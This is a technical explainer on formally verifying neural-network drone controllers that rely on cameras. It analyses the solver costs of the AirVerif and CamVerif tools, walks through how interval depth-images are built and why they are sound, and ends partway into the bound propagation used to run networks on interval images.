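Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoided merging altogether. They rounded the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the network, so one run of the network covers a whole cell, as with image-invariant regions. The search starts from collisions and works backwards. If every cell that a set of states overlaps leads to the command being considered, the search moves the set back without splitting it. Otherwise, it splits the set along the cell boundaries and keeps only the parts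 in cells that give that command.

Rounding produces no false positives, and engineers can choose the size of the cells, whereas the scene and the camera determine the cells for the camera-guided drone. However, a proof for the rounded system doesn't directly cover the original, which is slightly different. Bak and Tran had no proof to transfer. They refined the grid until they found collisions that also occur with the original networks.

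Choosing the cell size remains a problem in recent work. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned model in place of the camera. When the result for a cell is inconclusive, the method splits the cell along the dimension that most changes the controller's actions.

### Searching for crashes

FindCollisions works like CheckSafety, but it searches the regions in a different order and continues after it finds a crash. It ranks the regions by how directly their command steers the drone towards an obstacle. Each position has a danger value, the sum of 1/distance over the nearby obstacles, which rises fastest in the direction of the obstacles. A region's priority is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the drone's velocity.

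For example, suppose the only nearby tree is 30 degrees to the left. A region with the command "turn left" gets priority 1 because the vehicle would head straight for the tree. A region with "go straight" gets 0.87, and one with "turn right" gets 0.5.

Habeeb and colleagues tested the region search FindCollisions against single flights in the nine cases mentioned earlier. For the single flights, they divided the starting region into small blocks, picked a random point in each and ranked the points by the same formula. The table gives the results for each case and, where the paper reports it, the time CheckSafety took to find its first collision.

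| Edges in the scene | First collision, CheckSafety | First collision, FindCollisions | Collisions in 30 minutes, FindCollisions | Collisions in 30 minutes, single flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 13 s | 291 s | 1 | 0 |
| 42 | 6 s | 27 s | 4 | 0 |
| 51 | 7 s | 141 s | 6 | 0 |
| 57 | 4 s | 88 s | 12 | 0 |
| 78 | 334 s | 55 s | 7 | 0 |
| 171 | 190 s | 273 s | 3 | 0 |
| 786 | 69 s | 709 s | 3 | 0 |
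| 45 | not reported | 97 s | 3 | 15 |
| 186 | not reported | 357 s | 8 | 23 |

If the dangerous positions fill a thousandth of the starting cube, a hundred random flights have a 90% chance of missing them all. Single flights work better where collisions are common, because each one takes much less computation than finding a region.

The ranking works well, since the first path FindCollisions followed hit an obstacle in every case. Even so, it found its first collision sooner than CheckSafety in only one of the seven cases that allow a comparison. FindCollisions has to generate all the regions of a set before ranking them, and this usually took longer than CheckSafety took to follow a few unpromising paths. The exception was the scene with 78 edges, where CheckSafety explored 16 paths before it found a collision.

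The totals in the two right-hand columns count slightly different things. A simulated flight ends when it crashes. In the published pseudocode for FindCollisions, a region continues through the obstacle and can hit another one later, so a single path can add several collisions to the total. But each region collision can represent infinitely many crashing flights.

Engineers can use the collisions to retrain the network, but the new network needs a new proof. *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Habeeb's thesis at the Indian Institute of Science, develops ways to measure how far two versions of a network differ, with the aim of carrying a proof over from one to the other, and tests them on a rocket landing system. For the drone, retraining can change the commands, but the division of the starting cube stays valid because image-invariant regions depend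 only on the scene and the camera.

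## Why do vertices and edges slow the solver down?

Grouping reduces the number of paths, but AirVerif still has to divide every hull completely into image-invariant regions. According to Habeeb and colleagues (2023), the running time depends mainly on the size of the starting region and the numbers of vertices and edges in the scene. Vertices and edges affect the number of regions and also lengthen the formula that the solver has to satisfy to find each one.

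### One round of region generation

The SMT solver Z3 finds positions, and the Parma Polyhedra Library (PPL), which computes with flat-faced bodies called polyhedra, describes the region around each one.

1. Z3 receives the inequalities that describe the hull and finds a position inside it.
2. AirVerif calculates which pixel each vertex falls into from that position. PPL turns the conditions for staying in those pixels into a region.
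3. AirVerif adds the negation of the region to Z3's formula, so the next position has to lie outside it.
4. Z3 looks for another position. If it finds one, AirVerif returns to the second step. If Z3 shows that there is none, the list of regions is complete.

Z3 needs only one example to find a position in each earlier call, but in the last call it has to rule out every point in the hull to finish the list. A safety proof depends on the result of that last call.

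A one-dimensional case shows what Z3 has to solve. Suppose a drone can only be somewhere on a 10 mm line, and AirVerif has already found the regions from 2 to 4 mm and from 6 to 7 mm. The next position *x* must satisfy

(*x* < 2 or *x* ≥ 4) and (*x* < 6 or *x* ≥ 7).

Choosing one alternative from each bracket gives four combinations. One of them, *x* < 2 with *x* ≥ 7, is impossible, and the other three correspond to the gaps left on the line. With *k* regions, there are 2*ᵏ* combinations but at most *k* + 1 gaps.

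### How the formula grows

In three dimensions the brackets are much longer. Each vertex in view adds four inequalities, two for its pixel column and two for its row. The triangle in the earlier example therefore gives twelve, but four are duplicates because one corner is directly above another and two corners are at the same height. The other eight all bound the region. A position is outside the region if it violates at least one of them, so the negated region is an "or" with eight alternatives.

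For the smallest scene, with 24 vertices, the "or" can have 96 alternatives. If the starting cube contains about 12 regions, as estimated earlier, Z3's last call has to handle 12 such "or"s at once. There are 96¹², or about 6 × 10²³, ways to choose one alternative from each. Z3 avoids trying most of them. It makes the choices one at a time, and when some of the chosen inequalities contradict each other, it records them and skips every other combination that includes them all.

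The formula in each call also gets longer as the list grows. The first call contains no negated regions, the second contains one, and the last contains all *k*. The calls contain *k*(*k* + 1)/2 negated regions in total, which is 78 for 12 regions and 5,050 for 100. Even if the time for a call grew only in proportion to the length of its formula, ten times as many regions would take about a hundred times as long, unless Z3 could reuse much of its earlier work.

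Most of the inequalities are redundant. When *m* planes divide space, each plane is divided by the others into about *m*²/2 faces, and each face borders two pieces. The pieces therefore have about *m*³ sides in total, and since there are about *m*³/6 pieces, each has six sides on average. A region in a scene with 1,000 visible vertices should therefore have only a few faces, although its definition contains 4,000 inequalities. PPL can remove the redundant ones, which would shorten every "or", but it has to identify them first. Habeeb and colleagues do not report whether AirVerif does this before it negates a region.

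Vertices outside the field of view add conditions too, because they must stay outside. Such a vertex may lie beyond the left, right, top or bottom of the view, or behind the camera, so its condition is an "or" with five alternatives. The definition covers every vertex in the scene, even those of trees the drone has already passed, which cannot come back into view because the drone always moves forward.

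### Edges that cross the border of the view

A vertex is fixed, but the point where the border of the view cuts an edge moves with the camera. Suppose the drone is 4.5 metres above a level road, and the side of the road runs parallel to its course, two metres to the right. The bottom of the view cuts the side of the road 16.9 metres ahead, in the ninth pixel column to the right of centre. If the drone flies straight ahead at the same height, this point moves forward with it and stays in that column. If the drone rises by just over 6 cm, the point moves about 23 cm further away and into the eighth column.

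The definition of a region therefore includes a test for every edge at each of the four borders. An edge that crosses a border must keep crossing it in the same pixel, and no other edge may start to cross it. A scene with 36 edges needs 144 tests per region, and one with 5,187 edges needs 20,748.

Take the top border. A number α between 0 and 1 says how far along the edge a point lies. If this point is *x* to the side, *y* above and *z* ahead of the camera, it is on the border when

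*y* = *H*·*z*/(2*l*) and −*W*·*z*/(2*l*) ≤ *x* ≤ *W*·*z*/(2*l*),

where *W* and *H* are the width and height of the canvas and *l* is the focal length. Habeeb and colleagues write the sideways condition with another unknown, β, which runs from 0 at one end of the border to 1 at the other. They treat the depth *z* as a third unknown.

Edges are harder for the solver than vertices for two reasons. First, the formula multiplies β by *z*, and products of unknowns make it nonlinear. Second, the test for "no crossing" is a statement about all values of α, β and *z*. The solver can show that an edge crosses the border by finding one set of values, but it must rule out infinitely many to show that the edge does not cross. Negating a region swaps the two kinds of test, so statements about all values appear whether or not an edge crosses.

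Some algebra removes both problems. Unless an edge is parallel to the plane of the border, the line through the edge meets that plane exactly once, and α at that point is a linear function of the camera's position. Substituting this expression for α eliminates all three extra unknowns and leaves linear inequalities. Habeeb and colleagues do not report whether AirVerif makes this substitution before passing the constraints to Z3.

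Even in the simpler form, an edge can miss the top border in four ways. It can lie entirely above or entirely below the border's plane, or meet the plane too far left or too far right. A single convex polyhedron cannot express a choice among these four cases. A program can use a collection of polyhedra instead, but *Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification of Hardware*, an overview of these methods, explains that intersecting two collections means intersecting each member of one with each member of the other. Two edges therefore give up to 16 pieces, and three give up to 64.

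Nearly all of these pieces are empty in practice. Wherever the camera is within a 1 cm cube, most edges stay on the same side of every border, so their tests always succeed. A program could find these edges in advance and leave them out, but Habeeb and colleagues don't describe doing this.

### The cost of blocking what the solver has already found

AirVerif's loop lists all the solutions of a formula, which is a well-studied problem in logic. A solution assigns true or false to each basic statement in the formula. An image-invariant region likewise determines whether statements such as "the camera is to the left of this plane" are true.

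The usual way to find all solutions is to add the negation of each solution, called a blocking clause, after the solver finds it. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) describes this as simple to implement, but says that large numbers of clauses take up memory and slow the solver. The solver cannot discard these clauses because, as *Implementing Efficient All Solutions SAT Solvers* (2015) points out, it would then find the same solutions again.

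The slowdown affects unit propagation, which takes most of the running time in modern solvers. In the clause "A or B or C", the solver can conclude C once it has excluded A and B. It can conclude nothing from a clause with 96 alternatives until it has excluded 95 of them, but it has to keep track of the clause throughout.

Spallitta, Sebastiani and Biere (2024) measured the effect in *Disjoint Projected Enumeration for SAT and SMT without Blocking Clauses*. They built a solver that needs no blocking clauses and compared it with MathSAT5, which uses them. Both programs had the same arithmetic component, so the comparison was mainly between the search methods. With a limit of 20 minutes per formula, the new solver completed 287 of 400 synthetic formulas and MathSAT5 completed 243. The gap was widest for a set of 100 formulas that, like AirVerif's, contained only real-valued variables. The new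 solver completed 48 of these and MathSAT5 completed 18.

The new solver uses chronological backtracking. After each solution, it reverses its most recent choice and then works back through the earlier choices in order, so it never revisits a finished part of the search. According to *Extending CDCL-based Model Enumeration with Weights* (2026), such a solver cannot use restarts, because they would break this guarantee, and it performs best when solutions are dense.

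Image-invariant regions are sparse by this measure. In the earlier example with 1,000 vertices, about 185 planes crossed the cube, which allows 2¹⁸⁵ combinations of sides. At most about a million of those correspond to a region. The solver would also need a list of the planes at the start, whereas AirVerif finds them one region at a time. The results of Spallitta and colleagues show that blocking clauses slow solvers down, but not that AirVerif would run faster without them.

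*On Enumerating Short Projected Models* (2021) explains that a shorter blocking clause excludes more of the search space, so the solver needs fewer clauses. In AirVerif, a hidden vertex lengthens each clause and adds unnecessary regions.

Dividing the problem is another option. *Beyond Eager Encodings* (2026) used divide-and-conquer, among other techniques, to greatly speed up the related task of listing the contradictions among a formula's arithmetic statements. Habeeb and colleagues did something similar by hand, splitting a starting cube that was too difficult for Z3.

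### What the polyhedra cost

PPL uses the double description method (*The Parma Polyhedra Library*), which stores each polyhedron as both a list of inequalities and a list of corner points. For an unbounded polyhedron, the second list also includes the directions in which it extends forever. AirVerif builds regions by intersecting polyhedra, which means joining their lists of inequalities, and groups regions by taking convex hulls, which means joining their lists of corners. PPL therefore has to convert between the two descriptions repeatedly.

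*A Conversion Procedure for NNC Polyhedra* (Becchi and Zaffanella, 2017) describes the conversion from inequalities to corners, which adds one inequality at a time. Each inequality cuts the polyhedron along a plane. The procedure keeps the corners on the permitted side, discards those on the other side, and creates a new corner wherever the plane cuts an edge between a kept corner and a discarded one.

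In general, the work can grow exponentially with the number of inequalities. But camera positions have only three coordinates, and a three-dimensional polyhedron with *m* faces has at most 2*m* − 4 corners. A cube, with six faces and eight corners, reaches this limit.

A vertex on the line between two pixels belongs to only one of them, so half of the inequalities use "at least" and the other half use "less than". PPL's established method for handling "less than" adds a dimension. For example, the interval 1 ≤ *x* < 3 becomes a two-dimensional shape, and a three-dimensional region of camera positions becomes a four-dimensional body. A four-dimensional body with *m* faces can have up to *m*(*m* − 3)/2 corners, so the maximum for 100 faces rises from 196 in three dimensions to 4,850 in four.

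Real regions should stay far below that maximum, but the extra dimension also adds many redundant entries to the descriptions. Becchi and Zaffanella developed a representation without the extra dimension and report that it ran much faster in their tests in PPL.

Other libraries avoid the conversion by storing only inequalities. *A task-based approach to parallel parametric linear programming solving* (2020) uses this design to spread the work over several processors. It reports that an earlier single-processor library of the same type was competitive with double description.

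Habeeb and colleagues do not report how AirVerif's runtime divides between Z3 and PPL. But they usually trace hangs to a solver call that never returns, so Z3 seems to limit the tool more than PPL does.

### AirVerif's measured times

The 2023 experiments ran on a desktop computer with a 3.20 GHz Intel Core i7-8700 processor and 64 GB of memory. CheckSafety, which works without grouping, had its usual time limit of 30 minutes, and each Z3 call that searched for a new position was limited to three minutes.

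The table shows the safe cases. The starting region is a 1 cm cube except in the last row, where it is a block of 0.5 by 0.5 by 1 cm.

| Edges in the scene | Time to prove safety, with grouping | Result without grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2 min 58 s | safe after 54 s |
| 39 | 3 min 15 s | safe after 3 min 42 s |
| 66 | 4 min 0 s | 86 paths in 30 min |
| 100 (first scene) | 3 min 45 s | 24 paths in 30 min |
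| 100 (second scene) | 5 min 9 s | 30 paths in 30 min |
| 186 | 18 min 16 s | 47 paths in 30 min |
| 310 | 16 min 0 s | 42 paths in 30 min |
| 313 | 40 min 9 s | 38 paths in 30 min |
| 336 | 17 min 18 s | 53 paths in 30 min |
| 636 | 27 min 38 s | 15 paths in 30 min |
| 786 (smaller block) | 16 min 0 s | 9 paths in 30 min |

The 2024 paper repeats most of the times for grouping, but for the scene with 39 edges it gives 95 seconds instead of 195.

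As the number of edges rises from 36 to 636, a factor of 18, the time with grouping rises only by a factor of 9. This trend breaks at 786 edges, where AirVerif could prove safety only for the smaller block. Extrapolating from the first ten rows would have predicted about half an hour for that scene. In the 2024 comparison by Habeeb and colleagues, AirVerif failed to finish in every scene with more than 700 edges.

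Four of the smaller blocks make up the cube. AirVerif cannot handle the cube in one piece, but if the other three blocks took as long as the first, it could prove the whole cube safe in 64 minutes. The growth of the blocking clauses would explain this. A list with a quarter of the regions needs about a sixteenth of the blocking, so four of these lists together need about a quarter as much as the full list.

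### How much do edges explain?

Habeeb and colleagues observed in 2023 that the time to prove safety rises gradually with the number of edges. The table supports this over the full range. For the ten scenes with a 1 cm cube, the rankings by number of edges and by time with grouping have a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean the same order.

Most of that correlation comes from the difference between small and large scenes. Among the five scenes with 186 to 636 edges, the correlation is only 0.3. The scene with 313 edges took more than twice as long as the one with 336, and two and a half times as long as the one with 310. Even the two scenes with 100 edges differ in time by more than a third.

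The number of edges is also an imperfect measure of the number of vertices. The 2023 paper gives both counts only for its smallest scene, which has 36 edges and 24 vertices, and its largest, which has 786 of each. Two scenes with the same number of edges can therefore have quite different numbers of vertices, and each vertex adds its own pixel boundaries.

We can treat the total time as the product of the number of hulls, the number of regions in each hull, and the time needed to find each region. The edge count mainly affects the time needed to find each region.

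The number of hulls depends on the network's commands. Habeeb and colleagues do not explain why the scene with 313 edges was so slow, but their 2024 results suggest that drones in that scene received different commands and spread out over many routes. CamVerif, the successor to AirVerif that uses interval images, had to examine 548 positions of the starting cube along the way in that scene, compared with 12 in the scene with 336 edges. These counts are only a rough guide to AirVerif's running time, because CamVerif also follows routes that no drone takes. In one scene with 39 edges, CamVerif examined 84 positions, yet AirVerif finished in about two minutes.

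The number of regions in a hull depends on how close the vertices are to the camera, since a vertex at two metres adds five times as many boundaries as one at ten. The camera's view at two metres is only about 1.4 metres wide and 1.1 metres high, so few vertices fit into it. Even so, one detailed tree near the flight path can add more regions than a row of trees by the roadside. The scenes differ in where the obstacles are, at the side of the road in some and in the middle in others.

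Visibility affects the number of regions and the length of the formula differently. A vertex far outside the view divides no regions, but its conditions still lengthen the formula. A vertex that is in view but hidden behind a wall divides regions and lengthens the formula. A scene's total number of edges doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The size of the starting region can matter more than any other factor. AirVerif hung when the starting region was the 3 cm cube, even though the scene had only 39 edges.

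In the runs without grouping, large scenes were slower overall, but the number of edges poorly predicted the time per path in any particular scene. Dividing the 30 minutes by the number of completed paths gives an average of 34 seconds per path in the scene with 336 edges, but 75 and 60 seconds in the two scenes with 100 edges. The average rises to two minutes at 636 edges and more than three at 786, even though the 786-edge scene had a smaller starting block.

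### Nine hours for 22 regions

The Buildings scene, which has 5,187 edges, most clearly shows that the time per region can be the main problem. AirVerif found 22 regions there in more than nine hours, an average of over 24 minutes each.

In the smallest scene, the whole proof with grouping took 178 seconds and needed about a dozen hulls, or roughly 15 seconds per hull. With an estimated 12 regions per hull, AirVerif spent just over a second per region, including rendering the image and running the network. The Buildings scene has 144 times as many edges, but its regions took over a thousand times as long.

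The average doesn't show how the nine hours were distributed. Under the 2023 limit of three minutes per call, 22 calls could have taken at most 66 minutes. Either Habeeb and colleagues relaxed the limit for this comparison or AirVerif spent most of the time outside Z3, for instance building the regions. A single call that never returned could also account for much of the total.

Twenty-two regions are too few to explain the delay on their own. But a faster solver would not be enough. If 1,000 of the scene's vertices were in view, the cube would contain about 110,000 regions by the earlier estimate. Finding them would take five years at 24 minutes each, or 30 hours at one second each, just for the drone's first image. CamVerif does not list the regions of the whole scene, and it computed a single interval image for the same cube in three minutes.

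## What is an interval image, and how is it computed?

AirVerif stalls in detailed scenes because it needs the exact image from every position, which means computing every image-invariant region. CamVerif instead uses a single interval image for a region of positions. This image gives each pixel a range of colours that covers everything the camera could record there from any position in the region.

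Earlier verifiers of neural networks used ranges of colours to represent small disturbances of one picture, such as slight changes in brightness. Habeeb and colleagues use them to represent the different pictures that a camera takes as it moves through a scene. It is hard to find ranges that are certain to cover every picture without first producing all the pictures.

### From images to ranges

An interval image replaces each of the 7,203 numbers in the drone's camera image with a range, given by a lowest and a highest value between 0 and 255. The number of ranges stays the same however many different images the region contains.

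An interval image *I* stands for the set γ(*I*) of all images whose values all lie within the corresponding ranges. Conversely, any set of images *X* has a tightest interval image, α₀(*X*), whose ranges run from the lowest to the highest value that each pixel has in each colour across *X*. Every image in *X* therefore belongs to γ(α₀(*X*)).

γ(α₀(*X*)) usually contains many other images too. Suppose a camera with two grey pixels can record only the images (0, 100) and (50, 200). The ranges are 0 to 50 and 100 to 200, which allow 51 × 101 = 5,151 images, because an interval image does not record which values occur together.

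A method of building interval images is sound if the result always covers every image in *X*. The result may also include images outside *X*, which may cause spurious collisions, but if it leaves out an image in *X*, a real collision could go undetected.

### Three constructions

The most precise way to compute an interval image is to enumerate all the images and take the lowest and highest values of each pixel. This gives α₀(*X*) exactly, but it requires the complete list of image-invariant regions, as AirVerif does.

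A method that needs less computation treats each triangle as if it were alone in the scene. The program finds all the images of that triangle and turns them into ranges, then unites the ranges of all the triangles at each pixel. Here, the union of two ranges is the smallest range that contains both, so the union of 0 to 50 and 200 to 255 is 0 to 255.

This plain union ignores which triangle is in front. If a white wall hides a red cupboard from the camera, the union still includes red at the pixels where the cupboard would appear. It also includes the background colour at almost every pixel, because an image of a single triangle is mostly background.

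The construction that Habeeb and colleagues adopted also works triangle by triangle, but it keeps a range of depths as well as the colours. They call the result an interval depth-image. When the program combines the triangles, it uses the depths to discard any triangle that is certainly hidden.

### The adopted method, step by step

1. Take one triangle, ignore the rest of the scene, and divide the camera's region into image-invariant regions for that triangle alone.
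2. For each of these regions, find the pixels that the triangle covers. Give them the triangle's colour and a range of depths. Give all other pixels the background colour and an infinite depth.
3. Unite these interval depth-images, pixel by pixel, into a single one for the triangle. Repeat the first three steps for every other triangle.
4. At each pixel, compare the far ends of all the triangles' depth ranges. The smallest of them is the cut-off.
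5. Keep the triangles whose depth range begins at or before the cut-off, and unite their colour ranges. This gives the pixel's range in the final interval image.

The cut-off works because the triangle that sets it is never further away than the cut-off. Any triangle whose depth range begins beyond the cut-off is therefore always behind the triangle that sets it.

The depth ranges in the second step follow from the renderer's weighted average. Suppose the camera's *z*-coordinate varies from *z*min to *z*max within one of the triangle's regions. A corner at *z*ᵢ then has a depth between *l*ᵢ = *z*min − *z*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ = *z*max − *z*ᵢ. The weights *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂ at a pixel stay fixed within the region, so the depth there lies between

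*b*₀·*l*₀ + *b*₁·*l*₁ + *b*₂·*l*₂ and *b*₀·*u*₀ + *b*₁·*u*₁ + *b*₂·*u*₂.

Since the weights add up to one, this range is exactly as wide as the region is long in the direction of flight. In a 1 cm cube it is at most 1 cm wide.

The union in the third step can widen the range if the triangle slopes away from the camera, because the weights change when a corner moves into another pixel. For example, a patch of level road that stretches from 20 to 60 metres ahead, seen from a height of 4.5 metres, covers about 14 rows of the drone's image. If its near corners move down by one row, the computed depth at the pixels they leave changes by almost three metres.

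When the border of the view cuts a triangle, it creates new corners that shift as the camera moves. The method therefore collects all the points where the border can cut an edge from any camera position in the region. It then takes the smallest and largest difference in *z*-coordinate between any of these positions and any of these points.

This is safe but makes the range slightly wider than necessary. When the drone flies 1 cm forward over a level road, the cut moves forward with it and stays 16.9 metres ahead. But the formula also pairs the first camera position with the last cut and the last position with the first cut, so it gives a range 2 cm wide.

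### A red triangle in front of a green one

Habeeb and colleagues illustrate the method with a 10 by 10 pixel camera and a scene of two triangles on a white background, a red one at a depth of about 10 and a green one at about 20. The red triangle has four different images from the camera's region, and the green one has two.

The table shows the calculation for two pixels. Colours are written as (red, green, blue), so pure red is (255, 0, 0) and white is (255, 255, 255).

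| Stage | Pixel (6,3): colour | Pixel (6,3): depth | Pixel (8,3): colour | Pixel (8,3): depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle, image 1 | red | 10–10.5 | red | 10–10.5 |
| Red triangle, image 2 | red | 10–10.3 | red | 10–10.3 |
| Red triangle, image 3 | red | 10–10.5 | white | ∞ |
| Red triangle, image 4 | red | 10–10.3 | white | ∞ |
| Red triangle, united | (255, 0, 0) | 10–10.5 | (255, 0–255, 0–255) | 10–∞ |
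| Green triangle, image 1 | white | ∞ | green | 20–20.5 |
| Green triangle, image 2 | green | 20–20.5 | white | ∞ |
| Green triangle, united | (0–255, 255, 0–255) | 20–∞ | (0–255, 255, 0–255) | 20–∞ |
| Final interval image | (255, 0, 0) | | (0–255, 0–255, 0–255) | |

At pixel (6,3), the depth ranges end at 10.5 and at infinity, so the cut-off is 10.5. The green triangle's range begins at 20, beyond the cut-off, so the method discards the triangle. The final range contains only red, which matches the pixel's colour in every image. The plain union would have given this pixel the full range from 0 to 255 in all three colours.

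At pixel (8,3), both depth ranges extend to infinity because each triangle misses the pixel from some camera positions. The cut-off is therefore infinite, and both triangles remain. The union of their colour ranges covers the full range of every colour channel, so it allows all 16.7 million colours, including blue and black, although the camera can see no colours other than red, green and white there.

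Better depth information would not narrow the interval if all three colours really appear at this pixel. Red has no green or blue, green has no red, and white has the maximum of all three, so even the tightest interval image would span the full range in every channel.

### Where the saving comes from

The adopted method still divides the camera's region with Z3 and the Parma Polyhedra Library, but it never combines the boundaries of different triangles. Suppose one triangle's boundaries cut the starting cube into ten vertical slices and another's cut it into ten horizontal slices. Treating the triangles separately gives 20 regions, while AirVerif has to compute all 100 blocks formed where the slices intersect.

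The estimate from the section on image-invariant regions gives an average of about 1.5 regions per triangle for the drone's camera, a 1 cm cube and a triangle ten metres away. A surface with 1,000 vertices has up to about 2,000 triangles, so there can be roughly 3,000 regions to find.

| Camera | Vertices in view | Regions for the whole scene | Regions added up over the triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
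| 49 × 49 pixels | 1,000 | 110,000 | 3,000 |
| 49 × 49 pixels | 10,000 | 110 million | 31,000 |
| 1,920 × 1,080 pixels | 1,000 | 2.7 billion | 130,000 to 250,000 |

Ten times as many vertices means about a thousand times as many regions for the whole scene, but only ten times as many when each triangle has its own list. This holds even though separate lists repeat some work, since a vertex where six triangles meet appears in six calculations.

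Each solver call is also much easier. A region for one triangle depends on three vertices and three edges, so it needs at most 12 tests for edges that cross the border of the view, compared with 20,748 for a region for the whole Buildings scene. In every call, Z3 also has to exclude the regions already found, but there are usually only one or two.

Buildings has 5,187 edges and therefore at least 1,729 triangles, since each triangle has three edges. CamVerif takes three minutes to compute the first interval image, or at most about a tenth of a second per triangle.

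Hidden objects add a similarly modest amount of work. In the earlier example of a wall with furniture behind it, the 1,000 hidden vertices add about 3,000 small regions but do not subdivide the regions of other triangles. The depth comparison then removes the furniture from any pixel that a single wall triangle always covers.

### Why no image is missing

The soundness theorem in the 2024 paper, proved by following a single pixel, states that the interval image for a region covers every image the camera can take from that region.

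From any position in the region, the camera sees some triangle *t* at some depth *d* in a given pixel. That position belongs to one of the image-invariant regions for *t*, and the second step of the method recorded the colour of *t* and a depth range for that region. The range contains *d* because *d* is a weighted average of the depths of the triangle's three corners. Each corner's depth lies within its own limits, so *d* lies between the same weighted averages of the lower and upper limits.

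The method would discard *t* at the cut-off only if some other triangle *t*′ had a depth range that ended before the range of *t* began. In that case, *t*′ would be nearer than *t* at this pixel from the chosen position, and the camera would see *t*′ instead. But the camera sees *t* from that position, so the method keeps *t* and includes its colour in the final range.

The printed proof assumes that some triangle covers the pixel, but the argument also works when the pixel shows the background. If no triangle covers the pixel from the chosen position, every triangle's depth range there extends to infinity. The cut-off is then infinite, so all the triangles remain, and each triangle's colour range includes the background colour.

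### Triangles with more than one colour

The renderer blends the colours of a triangle's three corners, but the published formula for the interval depth-image uses only the first corner's colour.

The two agree if all three corners have the same colour, as in the red and green example. Otherwise the theorem fails. For example, if a triangle has one black corner and two white ones, the renderer produces a light grey of value 170 at a pixel where the three weights are equal. If the black corner comes first in the list, the formula gives a range from 0 to 0, which does not contain 170.

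The interval image then does not contain the real image. The network might output a command for the real image that the verifier never checks, so the verifier could report "safe" for a drone that crashes.

The repair is simple for a triangle wholly in view. Its weights stay fixed within each of its own image-invariant regions, so the method can blend the three corner colours once and record the exact result. If the border of the view cuts the triangle, the method would need a range of colours for each new corner and would have to blend those ranges as it already blends depths.

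Habeeb and colleagues do not say whether every triangle in their test scenes has a single colour, or whether CamVerif's code follows the printed formula.

### Where the ranges become too wide

Most pixels in an interval image have narrow ranges, because a small camera movement barely changes a low-resolution image. If the camera moves within a 1 cm cube, a vertex ten metres away has about a 7% chance of changing its pixel column.

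When a vertex moves to a different pixel, the outline of its triangle jumps, and some pixels along the border show the object in one image and the background in another. The range for each of these pixels must cover both colours and everything in between, so a pixel that switches between a black trunk and a white sky gets a range that includes every shade of grey.

The published steps widen these ranges more than necessary. The third step adds the background colour to the range of any triangle that sometimes misses the pixel, even if another object always hides the background. Suppose a trunk with a grey value of 60 stands in front of a wall with a value of 120, and the background is white (255). A pixel at the edge of the trunk is either 60 or 120 in every real image, but its range in the interval image is 60 to 255. The method could avoid this by storing the background separately, as a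 surface at infinite depth that only counts when the cut-off is infinite.

A similar loss occurs inside a surface, along the seams between its triangles. For example, suppose a white wall ten metres away is made of two triangles, and a red cupboard stands five metres behind it. At a pixel on the seam, one triangle covers the pixel from some positions and its neighbour covers it from the others. Each triangle therefore has a depth range from 10 metres to infinity, and neither range excludes the cupboard. Red enters the pixel's range, although the wall hides the cupboard in every image. If the program computed regions for the two triangles together, it would find that one of them is always in front of the cupboard, but it would have to combine their boundaries, which is the computation the method was designed to avoid.

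Overlapping depth ranges cause the remaining losses. A poster one millimetre in front of a wall is always nearer than the wall, but in a 1 cm cube both can have a depth range up to 1 cm wide. These ranges overlap, so the colour range of every pixel in the poster includes the wall's colour. The depth ranges separate if the verifier splits the cube into pieces less than a millimetre long in the direction of flight. The depth ranges of sloping surfaces such as the road overlap with those of other objects more easily, since a one-row shift can widen them by metres.

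In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured the precision of these interval images while developing a method for another type of scene. They rendered two of the 2024 scenes, one with pine trees and one built from street-map data, at 49 by 49 pixels. The camera could move 1 to 3 cm in either direction along each axis. For each pixel, they calculated the distance between the lowest and highest colours, on a scale where the distance from black to white is about 1.73.

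The average distance was between 0.03 and 0.14 in the eight tests, while the largest distance in any pixel was between 1.25 and 1.65. In the least precise test, at most 9% of the pixels could have had a range as wide as the widest one. These distances overstate the loss of precision because they include real differences between the images as well as the surplus that the method adds. Enlarging the camera's region had little effect on the average. In the pine-tree scene, it did not change when the permitted movement doubled from 1 to 2 cm, and in the street scene, it rose from 0.11 to 0.14 at one camera position when the movement tripled.

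## What does it cost to run a neural network on an interval image?

AirVerif runs the network once on each image it renders. A network ten times larger would take roughly ten times as long per image, but the rest of the method would stay the same. CamVerif has to find every command that the network could give for any image within the interval image's ranges, so it can't just run the network once.

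These images form a box with 7,203 dimensions, one for each colour value. The box contains too many images to test one by one. Even if only 100 of the values could vary, with two options each, there would be about 10³⁰ images. A neural network verifier instead calculates limits on the network's output that hold for the whole box.

### Interval and linear bounds

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero.

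Take a tiny network with two pixels, *x* and *y*, each anywhere between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It has two neurons:

*a* = ReLU(*x* − *y*) and *b* = ReLU(*x* + *y*).

Suppose the score for "go straight" exceeds the score for "turn left" by *D* = *b* − *a* + 0.25. If *D* is positive for every image in the box, the network never outputs "turn left" for those images.

Interval bound propagation carries a lowest and a highest value through the network, one operation at a time. Here *x* − *y* lies between −1 and 1, so *a* lies between 0 and 1. The sum *x* + *y* lies between 0 and 2, and so does *b*. The lower bound on *D* is therefore 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75, which does not rule out a left turn. This takes little more work than running the network twice, but the bound is too pessimistic because it combines *b* = 0, which requires both pixels to be black, with *a* = 1, which requires *x* to be white.

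Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the pixels. Since *x* + *y* is never negative, *b* is exactly *x* + *y*. The sign of *x* − *y* is undecided, so the method encloses *a* between straight lines. The upper line runs from 0 at *x* − *y* = −1 to 1 at *x* − *y* = 1, which gives *a* ≤ (*x* − *y* + 1)/2. Substituting this into *D* gives

*D* ≥ *x* + *y* − (*x* − *y* + 1)/2 + 0.25 = *x*/2 + 3*y*/2 − 0.25.

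The right-hand side has a minimum of −0.25, when both pixels are black, which is closer to the truth but still not a proof.

### Branch and bound

The remaining error comes from the undecided neuron, and a verifier can remove it by treating the two signs separately.

- If *x* − *y* is at least zero, then *a* = *x* − *y* and *D* = 2*y* + 0.25.
- If *x* − *y* is negative, then *a* = 0 and *D* = *x* + *y* + 0.25.

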